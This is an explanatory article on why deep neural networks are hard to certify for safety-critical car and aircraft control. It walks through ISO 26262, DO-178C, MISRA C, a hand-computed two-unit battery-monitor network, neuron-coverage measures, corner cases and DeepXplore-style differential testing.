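# Why deep neural networks are hard to certify for safety-critical control

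## What certification demands and what a neural network offers

A deep neural network is a function that chains many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Its behaviour is set by a training procedure rather than written by a person. The procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and the trained network then runs on new inputs. Carmakers use such networks to find pedestrians and lane markings in camera images, and aircraft manufacturers are trying them for runway detection and collision avoidance. Where a wrong output could injure someone, the manufacturer has to show an authority or an independent assessor that the product is safe enough. The methods for showing this were developed for software that programmers write line by line from written requirements.

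*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers on machine learning, or software whose rules come from data. It found no method for certifying such software, in the sense of an outside party confirming in writing that a product or process meets specified requirements. The way ordinary safety software gets approved helps explain why.

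### How conventional safety software gets approved

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of the car standard ISO 26262, describes a system with two temperature sensors. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. Suppose the sensors sit in the battery pack of an electric car.

Engineers begin with hazard analysis, listing the ways the system could hurt someone and judging how bad each would be. Here a broken sensor might report a normal temperature while the cells overheat and the pack catches fire. For cars, engineers rate the severity of the injury, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could still avert the harm. In aviation, the worse the consequence, the rarer the failure must be. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an advisory circular from the US Federal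 Aviation Administration (FAA), called this an "inverse relationship" between probability and severity. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which in the European bands set out by Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the assessment criteria across transport airplane systems, including flight controls and powerplants.

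The analysis yields an assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be, given the possible harm. For software, the standards require more reviews, stricter tests and more independence between the people who build and the people who check as the level rises. The level is not a failure rate, because programs do not wear out and a mistake is either in the code or not.

Then the engineers refine the requirements. "The battery shall not overheat unnoticed" becomes a system requirement for two sensors and a comparison. That leads to a software requirement that if the two readings differ by 5 °C or more, the software shall command the safe state within, say, 100 milliseconds. The code subtracts one reading from the other, takes the absolute value and compares it with 5. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes the same process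 in aircraft, from functions to systems to single items of software and hardware. The links have to run in both directions, so that an assessor can trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, and any requirement to its code and test.

Reviewers check each refinement by comparing the software requirement with the system requirement, and the code with the software requirement. Testers take their cases from the requirement. They try readings 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 degrees apart, with either sensor the warmer one, then a disconnected sensor and a reading outside the physical range. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* stresses these last two cases, since approval in aviation covers equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data as well as normal operation. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share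 of the code that the tests have exercised, and must explain any code that the tests never reach. The V-model is a diagram of this process, with refinement down the left and testing up the right.

Finally, someone who did not build the system examines the evidence. ISO distinguishes between reviewing individual documents, auditing the process, and assessing whether the product achieves the standard's objectives. In aviation, the applicant submits plans and summaries to the authority and must provide further data on request. Makers of industrial components often hire a testing body, such as a German TÜV. People sometimes call this third-party assessment "safety certification", according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) by the consultancy Gofore.

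### Three standards and their levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 for the highest risks. Standards for machinery, process plants, nuclear power and cars apply its principles. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives 2010 as the date of the current second edition and early 2027 as the expected date of the third. According to the summary in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the first part of the new edition will clarify how artificial intelligence fits within its scope, but will limit the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refer to outside guidance.

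ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. Its automotive safety integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Requirements rated "QM", below ASIL A, need only ordinary quality management. Engineers may split a requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower ASIL, so that one ASIL D requirement becomes, for example, two at ASIL B. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) lists this decomposition among the standard's critical concepts. Decomposition works only if the elements are sufficiently independent, because otherwise one cause can disable both. ISO published the second edition in 2018 and has a draft replacement for its software part.

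DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C, covers software on board aircraft. Its levels, commonly written as design assurance levels DAL A to DAL D, descend in severity. Level A applies where a software error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and Level D where the effect would be minor. For each level, the document sets objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence needed to show that they have been met. DO-178C is not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable means of compliance and allows for others, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*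 (2017) takes the same position and requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. This freedom has mattered little in practice. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary route to approval on commercial airplanes for about two decades.

ISO 26262 never uses the term "neural network", as *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out. A bigger problem is that the standard covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may have computed exactly what its weights prescribe, on sound hardware, with no error in the code. It is debatable whether that is a malfunction, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault. In aviation, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds the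 main mismatch in the development process, because data-driven development is iterative while the standards expect documents to pass through successive phases. The same paper reports that developers have nevertheless shown compatibility up to DAL C for selected functions, such as classifying runway signs. The difficulty of certification therefore increases with the assurance level.

### What MISRA C is, and what it is not

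Much of the software in cars and aircraft is written in C, which lets programmers write statements whose effect the language definition leaves open. The MISRA C guidelines restrict C to constructs whose behaviour people and tools can predict and check more easily. MISRA, an organisation that began in the British motor industry, launched the guidelines in 1998, and rail, aerospace, military and medical developers have since adopted them. *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* (Flaherty, 2025) reports the release of the 2025 edition, which updates the major revision of 2023.

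A car manufacturer claims compliance with MISRA and offers the claim as one piece of evidence in a larger case, typically to meet the coding-guideline requirements of ISO 26262. Cars are not certified to MISRA, and MISRA issues no certificates. To support the claim, the developer must establish a disciplined process, the exact guidelines in force, how effectively they are enforced, the extent of any deviations, and the status of components from outside the project. A deviation is a documented and justified departure from a guideline, and a project may have many and still claim compliance. Outside components will matter a great deal for neural networks, because most projects take their network software from somewhere else.

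Compliant code can still do the wrong thing. Suppose the programmer of the battery monitor forgets the absolute value and checks whether x1 − x2 is at least 5. If the first sensor is at 64 °C and the second at 71 °C, the result is −7, so the fault goes unreported. A test with the second sensor warmer would expose the mistake, but a rule checker would not, because the line can satisfy every MISRA guideline.

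### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network can do the same comparison. It needs two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units in the layer between input and output, which engineers call a hidden layer:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)  
y = h1 + h2

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the nonlinear step. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each hidden unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs. The first unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights −1 and 1, and the output adds their results with weights of 1. Each of these three sums also has a constant term, called the bias, which is zero here. Six weights and three biases, nine numbers in all, therefore define the network.

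If x1 = 71 and x2 = 64, the first hidden unit computes 71 − 64 = 7, and ReLU leaves it at 7. The second computes 64 − 71 = −7, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is y = 7 + 0 = 7, above the limit of 5, so the system goes to its safe state. If the readings are swapped, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 7. The output is always |x1 − x2|, the absolute difference between the readings. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass, and running a finished network this way is called inference.

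Engineers chose these weights by hand. Training would instead start from random weights, compare the network's outputs with the correct ones over many examples, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It would more likely end at values such as 0.998 and −1.003 than at exactly 1 and −1, and someone would then have to decide how much error the battery can tolerate.

The example also shows how little a network's code determines its behaviour. If the weight of x2 in the first hidden unit is changed from −1 to −0.9 and both sensors read 64 °C, the first unit computes 64 − 57.6 = 6.4, the second still gives 0, and the monitor reports a fault although the sensors agree. The code is unchanged because the weights are data that the program reads, so a check against MISRA C would give the same result for both networks.

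Even the good one can protect the battery only as well as the surrounding system allows. If both sensors fail in the same way, y correctly stays below 5 and the fault goes undetected. ISO uses the two sensors as an example of this type of fault, called a common mode failure.

Real networks have the same structure but are much larger. The networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, count as small. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, with about 13,000 weights and biases in total. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, has about 25 million, and many later networks are far larger. The inputs can also be much larger, as a single colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of 6.2 million numbers. With one byte for each, the number of possible images has about 15 million digits, so no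 test campaign covers a noticeable fraction of them.

### Where a network sits between sensor and actuator

A self-driving car repeats a loop many times a second. Sensors deliver raw measurements, perception software turns them into a description of the surroundings, a planner chooses a path, a controller computes commands, and actuators turn the wheels or press the brakes. The car moves, and the sensors measure again. A perception network takes a camera image and produces a list of objects with their positions. A control network takes a few numbers describing the vehicle and its surroundings, such as speeds, distances and angles, and produces a command.

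If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the object list omits her, the planner finds a free path, the controller holds the speed, and the brake receives no command, even though every downstream component meets its specification. A miss in a single image often does no harm, because tracking software carries objects over from one image to the next, but if the miss lasts half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. Detecting an object that is not there can cause emergency braking on a motorway. A control network outputs the command itself, so the actuator carries out an erroneous command unless another component limits or rejects it.

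Engineers have a better chance of specifying correct behavior in advance for a control network. Each input has a physical meaning and a known range, so they can require, for example, that the network not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead, near and approaching. Sometimes an older algorithm supplies the correct answers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in which a compact network replaces a known but computationally demanding algorithm. The function is only advisory, at DAL D. Correct behavior is harder to specify for other control tasks, such as merging a car into a lane with a network trained by trial, error and reward. Engineers can easily write "do not collide" as a requirement, but it is hard to specify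 which gap the network should choose in dense traffic.

Developers usually cannot write a complete requirement for perception. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway. No text or model can define every way it may look under all lighting conditions, weather and sensor errors. Developers therefore collect images, possibly millions of them, and hope that the data will complete the requirement. They must then describe the conditions in which the function has to work, called its operational design domain, and show that the images represent those conditions. A network that maps camera images directly to steering angles performs both perception and control, so it has the same specification problem.

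### "Non-deterministic" networks

A trained neural network whose weights no longer change is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. Non-determinism therefore doesn't explain why such a network is hard to certify, although it is often given as the reason. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, for example, lists non-determinism among the problems with neural networks that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, identifies.

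Training involves randomness because it starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Two runs therefore produce different networks, but this variation ends when the engineers freeze the weights. A system that kept learning in service would also change its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA distinguishes these "learning" systems from "learned" ones and will begin with approvals of learned systems. The computer can also introduce small differences, because the order of operations can affect rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the machine works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts first. Parallel processors do not always add in the same order, but developers can prevent these differences by fixing the order.

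The main difficulty is predicting a network's output for an input that nobody has tried. A change too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable" and add that similar inputs bring consistent responses. This is fair as a claim about averages over data like the training data, but such changes make it too strong for a single input.

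For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its number through, or off, and each pattern of on and off units reduces the network to one linear formula. The two-unit network uses two formulas, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, both easy to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and so up to 2 to the power of 300 patterns, a number with 91 digits. Far fewer occur in practice, but a test in the region where one formula applies gives no guarantee about neighbouring regions.

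### The concerns of 2021 and the three obstacles

The aviation industry set out its concerns early. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), issued jointly by the engineering standards body SAE International as AIR6988 and by EUROCAE as ER-022, compared the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with a typical machine-learning development. According to a summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, the existing standards make no provision for specifications that consist of data. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which the usual verification is poor at detecting. Designers and users may be unable to interpret what the network does, and its statistical measures of performance fit badly with the conventional systems around it. The committee concluded that traditional methods are not enough on their own, and both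 the FAA and EASA endorsed its concerns. Because the established kinds of evidence cannot show whether networks are safe, the same committee went on to draft a new standard for learned components.

Three obstacles stand out for the engineer who has to assemble the evidence. A network can fail in a corner case, a situation nobody foresaw, because its developers used training data in place of a requirement that nobody could write out in full. Someone can also create an adversarial input by deliberately altering what the network sees, perhaps with a few stickers on a road sign, so that it gives a wrong output. Finally, the software used to build and run networks, especially general frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, was not written to coding rules such as MISRA C.

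## Tracing requirements to a trained network and measuring test coverage

A safety file starts by listing each requirement and where the product meets it. Suppose a car brakes based on the output of a neural network that processes camera images, and the requirement is to "detect every pedestrian within 50 m". Engineers can check the distance with a laser scanner, but the "pedestrian" part of the requirement is harder to check.

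*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) tries to define "pedestrian" with rules. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is very likely a pedestrian. But this rule leaves out someone in a wheelchair or someone behind a parked van. A second rule, that pedestrians are less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall, excludes lamp posts but not dogs or litter bins. More rules would improve the definition but not complete it, because they rely on words like "leg" and "torso", which nobody can fully define in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

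In practice, labellers define the requirement by drawing a box around each pedestrian in the training images. If they skip people who are almost entirely out of sight, the network learns to skip them too, whether or not anyone wrote that down. Each image also settles only its own case, while a written condition such as "if the two readings differ by 5 °C or more" settles an unlimited number, including untried ones. For this reason, Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification. A network's agreement with its training set proves little, since training produces that agreement.

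The word "every" is a separate problem because perception networks typically make some errors on their test data. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating each failed software test as serious at every ASIL. The standard tolerates a low failure rate in hardware because nobody can eliminate random faults, whereas programmers can correct a known software error. But retraining a network to detect one missed pedestrian may cause it to miss another.

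### Why no weight stands for a requirement

Even if the company accepts the labelled images as its requirement, it still has to show which parts of the network meet that requirement. This is possible for the two-unit battery monitor because a reviewer can write next to each weight which reading it adds or subtracts.

ResNet-50 uses nearly all of its 25 million weights to process every image, whether it contains a pedestrian, a lorry or an empty road. Training adjusted the weights together to reduce the error over all the examples, so no single weight is responsible for pedestrians or the 50 m limit.

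Tracing also fails in the other direction, from the network back to its requirements. Nobody can usefully say which requirement justifies a particular weight. Setting that weight to zero would probably have no measurable effect, but the same may be true individually of thousands of weights that together matter a great deal.

An engineer might still find a group of units that respond to legs, but the finding could be out of date after the next training run. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that retraining on a slightly different data set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, even where its behaviour stays similar.

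Engineers can trace how a network's weights were produced, but an assessor can't learn from that history what the weights do. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the European aviation agency expects applicants to document the history, from the raw recordings through data preparation and training runs to the delivered model, as part of what the agency calls learning assurance. If the network later misses pedestrians at dusk, the record helps engineers find the cause, perhaps a batch of wrongly labelled images.

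### Requirements that engineers can write

Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers check, before training a network, whether they can specify the function completely, and program it if they can. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" meets this condition, because laser scanners, radar and ordinary signal processing are enough to do it. It can replace a requirement to detect pedestrians, since a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians, but the car may then brake for a cardboard box. The stricter requirement is also inadequate when the car has to distinguish people from other obstacles, for instance when it can no longer avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

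When engineers cannot completely specify a function, they can instead use the strongest partial description of its behaviour they can formulate, together with a set of requirements on the data. For a pedestrian detector, the partial description might include a height limit of 8 feet and rules that shifting an image one pixel to the right or adding snow must not change a pedestrian's classification. Such rules also apply to images that nobody has collected yet, which gives them some of the generality of a proper requirement. However, testing the snow rule requires software that adds snow to images and evidence that the artificial snow resembles real snow.

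The data requirements depend on the operational design domain. If the pedestrian detector is for urban roads at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not snow, the engineers might require a minimum number of images for each combination of light, weather and distance, with quotas for children and wheelchair users. They would also specify how much of a person must be visible before labellers draw a box, and have a second person check a sample of the labels.

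Performance requirements should set a maximum miss rate for each condition, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate in one condition is dangerously high. For example, if a network misses 49 of the 9,800 daytime pedestrians in a test set and 60 of the 200 nighttime ones, its overall miss rate is 1.1%, but its miss rate at night is 30%.

An assessor can follow all of these links, from the requirement for night images to a folder of images and a count of them, and from the permitted miss rate at night to a test report. But nobody can show that the list of conditions is complete. If the team didn't think of people in carnival costumes, for example, it would not have required images of them.

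### Statement, branch and condition coverage

In conventional software, structural coverage gives some protection against such oversights. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage also counts the outcomes of decisions, so an "if" is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition both true and false.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, matters where a decision combines several conditions. Suppose the battery monitor goes to its safe state if the readings differ by at least 5 °C or if a sensor is disconnected. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true.

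ISO 26262 lists statement coverage, decision coverage, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) as measures for testing software units. DO-178C requires statement coverage at Level C and adds decision coverage at Level B and MC/DC at Level A. When coverage falls short, ISO 26262 lets the developer add tests or justify the gap.

A hand-written version of the monitor shows why this works. It computes the difference and flips the sign if necessary:

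```c
d = x1 - x2;
if (d < 0)
    d = -d;
```

A test with the readings 1 and 0 never reaches the last line. The coverage tool marks that line as unexecuted, so the tester adds a case in which the second sensor is warmer. Coverage helps here because different parts of the code handle the two cases.

### Full coverage with a wrong weight

A program for the two-unit network would normally use a loop. The biases are zero, so the code can leave them out:

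```c
float w[2][2] = {{1, -1}, {-1, 1}};

float network(const float x[2])
{
    float y = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float s = 0;
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
            s = s + w[i][j] * x[j];
        if (s < 0)
            s = 0;
        y = y + s;
    }
    return y;
}
```

With the input (1, 0), the first hidden unit gives s = 1, so the "if" condition is false. The second gives s = −1, so the condition is true and the program sets s to 0. The function returns 1, which is correct. This one test executes every statement and takes both branches, and because the "if" contains only one condition, it also achieves full MC/DC.

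If the second unit's weights change from (−1, 1) to (−1, 0.5), the input (1, 0) still produces the sums 1 and −1, the function still returns 1, and coverage is still 100%. But the input (0, 1) now gives 0.5 instead of 1. The error is larger at real temperatures. With the first sensor at 64 °C and the second at 71 °C, the sums are −7 and −28.5, the program turns both into zero, and the monitor reports no difference.

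A tester working from the written requirement would have tried a case where the second sensor was warmer and caught this. The pedestrian detector has no such requirement, and the coverage figure cannot make up for its absence. All units run through the same few lines of code, and the differences between cases are in the weights, which the coverage tool treats as data. A network with 25 million weights can use much the same loop. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Program coverage gives no information about the weights, but engineers should still measure it because it reveals, for example, code for a type of layer that the network does not contain.

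### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

The car standard demands much more than specification and coverage. Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the software part of the first edition (2011), including 34 for individual software units. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside a unit and would program the connections between units by hand. They then sorted the 34 techniques by whether they work unchanged, need adapting or make no sense for a trained model.

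About 40% of the techniques fell into the last group, including a ban on using the same variable name twice, which has no counterpart in a set of weights. Because reviewers cannot read a network, they could keep the walk-through, in which people read through the design together, only in an adapted form. Most techniques that carried over unchanged, such as testing boundary values, do not depend on the unit's internals. Fault injection also remained usable, since a tester can break connections or alter weights at random. The result is better for the techniques that the standard highly recommends, but most of those that carry over apply at the lower ASILs. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard name the purpose of each technique, such as making the implementation easier to understand, and leave the means open.

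The count does not show which obstacle is the most serious. In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki calculated this for the standard's verification and testing methods. They gave a method one point where the standard recommends it and two where it highly recommends it, then averaged the points over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
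|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot understand the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The missing specification is therefore a much bigger obstacle to testing than the opaque weights. Each row covers one obstacle in isolation, but a pedestrian detector has both. The percentages also depend on the researchers' judgement of each method and don't measure how many faults a method would find.

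*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops at which researchers met experts from Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. To keep the discussion concrete, the participants worked with a camera system that detects animals on the road. It should neither miss an animal nor brake sharply for one that isn't there, even at dusk or with the sun in the lens.

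Workshop participants mostly raised questions. They asked whether an assessor should treat a wrong classification like a random hardware failure, with a target rate, which measure of accuracy belongs in the requirements, and what counts as sufficient coverage for a network. Some asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for safety requirements, and the group considered verifiable low-level requirements one of the greatest challenges. Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found no proposed solution that addressed how to specify requirements.

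Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, mainly from the car and aerospace industries. Twenty-nine said their organisation found verifying machine learning particularly challenging, and only ten thought their organisation was well prepared. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and none of the respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the results reflect respondents' impressions more than the state of their industries. Borg and colleagues concluded that the gap required new standards rather than amendments to ISO 26262.

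### Coverage measures made for networks

Meanwhile, researchers had begun to answer the question about coverage. If the programmer of the battery monitor writes out the loop so that each hidden unit has its own "if", the input (1, 0) covers only half of the branches. Full coverage requires a second test, such as (0, 1), which exposes the wrong weight of 0.5.

Neuron coverage applies a similar idea without rewriting the program. *DeepXplore* (2017), better known for its method of searching for failures, introduced the measure. A neuron is simply a unit, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

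neuron coverage = number of units with an output above t on at least one test ÷ number of units

Neuron coverage measures the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage, but it rises more slowly than code coverage, which reaches 100% almost immediately. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, running all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

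Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold, t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six units in which the same activations yield 67% coverage at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

Tests can achieve full neuron coverage and still miss an error, even in a very small network. The earlier faulty monitor, which has −0.9 instead of −1 in its first unit, raises a false alarm at 64 °C. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) both return the correct value of 1. Together they activate each hidden unit once, so with t = 0 they cover 100% of the hidden layer without revealing the error. The problem grows in larger networks because the output depends on which units are active together.

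Later measures ask more of the tests:

| Measure | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Reach each of k equal sections of the range of values that a unit took in training |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push each unit both above and below that range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Push each unit above that range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Make each unit one of the k most active in its layer |
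| Sign-sign coverage | Show that a change of sign in one unit can, on its own, change the sign of a unit in the next layer |

The last of these adapts MC/DC, with units in place of conditions. It is hard to apply even to the battery monitor. The monitor's two hidden sums have opposite signs unless the readings are equal, so a tester can hardly change one while holding the other fixed. The measure also takes a lot of computation, which grows roughly with the square of the number of tests and the square of the network's size, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), Usman, Sun and colleagues provide a tool that computes the first four measures and an adaptation of MC/DC. They tried it on small image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for steering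 a taxiing aircraft.

A different approach, surprise adequacy, measures how much the network's response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data, without assessing units individually.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A coverage measure is useful as evidence only if tests with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Early studies seemed to show this, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults probably came from the test generators' search for adversarial inputs, with high coverage as a by-product. Such inputs exist nearly everywhere in the finely divided space that the measures define. Another study found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

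Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest test of the idea described here. They took two standard algorithms that alter an image slightly until the network gives a wrong output, and added a term that rewards activating more units. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, six that classified images and two that computed steering angles for a car. They then compared each suite's neuron coverage with the number of successful attacks, the realism of the images, and how evenly the outputs were spread over the possible answers.

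Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and faults found, while 33 showed a negative one. Coverage was also negatively correlated with how natural the images were in 44 of 64 results. This matters for a safety file because a failure on an image that no camera could take gives little evidence of how the network would behave on the road.

The experiment is limited, however, because its algorithms had to pursue wrong outputs and high coverage at the same time, and pursuing the second can easily make them less successful at the first. The results are therefore stronger evidence against generating tests to raise coverage than against measuring the coverage of ordinary road images. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a lack of correlation and do not call neuron coverage useless.

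Other studies have examined whether high-coverage tests help improve a network. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared retraining on such tests with existing adversarial training methods. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that retraining on tests that raised coverage improved networks no more than retraining on other tests.

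Newer measures have not resolved the problem. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites results suggesting that it is difficult with the earlier measures to combine good error detection with sensitivity to the variety of the tests. One proposed successor is based on the distribution of values across a whole layer. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026) reviews it critically. An applicant who reports 95% neuron coverage today has no established way to show an assessor what that number means for safety.

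*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, recommends combining coverage measures that depend on the network's structure with others that do not. It notes that the structural measures are burdensome to use because developers retrain so often. Coverage of the operational design domain avoids this problem, because retraining does not change, for example, the number of test images that contain a child at 40 m, at night and in the rain.

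## Finding the corner cases nobody listed

A corner case is a rare situation or combination of conditions, within or near the operational design domain, that the system handles wrongly or that nobody has tested. Requirements and image quotas cover only what someone has thought of, so developers have to search for the rest.

### Five levels and three causes

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts camera corner cases into five levels, from easiest to hardest to detect. Most of the examples below come from *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), which also separates hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, from physical effects, such as dirt.

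| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the image values | Dirt on the lens, or overexposure |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | A network trained on European roads drives in the United States |
| Object | A single object | An animal on the road |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | People pictured on a billboard |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | Someone breaks a traffic rule |

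The scenario level is the hardest because a single image may look normal. A man waiting at the kerb looks much the same whether or not he is about to step out.

The levels describe where something unusual appears but not why a network fails. A network may fail because its training data contain too few examples of something, perhaps 200 wheelchair users among a million pedestrians. Collecting more examples usually helps. A network may also fail because the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a new type of vehicle, in which case more of the same data will not help.

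The remaining cause is a rare combination of ordinary conditions. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, one in five appears at night, one in ten in rain and one in ten partly behind a parked car. If these conditions are independent, one pedestrian in 250,000 meets all four, so a data set with a million pedestrians contains about four of them. Setting a quota for each combination cannot solve this, because 30 conditions give 27,405 combinations of four.

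*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) starts from the distribution of the data instead of from examples. It separates changes in how familiar things look from unfamiliar kinds of things, and adds cases where the current image lacks the necessary information. For example, a driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might run out, even though no child is visible.

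On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If so, more training images of children would have made little difference. It is still unclear how fast the car should have been going near a school, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating how Waymo's cars are intended to behave in school zones.

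### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, for example if labellers are told to skip people who are mostly hidden, or in performance, if the network misses people it was meant to detect.

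The standard divides all driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose a test driver discovers that the pedestrian detector misses people carrying large umbrellas. The discovery moves this scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. If the engineers then retrain the network and show that it detects these people reliably enough, the scenario moves to Area 1. They can also restrict the operational design domain, for instance by excluding rain, so that the system no longer has to handle the scenario.

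Developers try to make Area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, as small as possible, but they cannot observe its size. A team that finds 40 hazardous scenarios in a year may have five or 5,000 left to find. With enough miles, test driving can put a probable upper bound on how often the remaining scenarios occur, but it does not identify them. Area 3 can also grow when a new software version mishandles a scenario that the old one handled well.

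### Comparing networks with each other

A search needs a way to recognise a failure. Developers normally compare the network's output with a label, but nobody has labelled the millions of images a search might generate. *DeepXplore* instead gives the same image to several networks built for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This is differential testing, an old technique for ordinary software. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls it a "pseudo-oracle" because it stands in for a known correct answer.

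The search starts with an image x that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j at random and then changes the image to increase this quantity:

objective = sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first two terms push the chosen network away from the original answer while keeping the others on it. The last term is the output of a unit n that no test has activated, so increasing it raises neuron coverage. The constants λ1 and λ2 set the relative weights of the terms.

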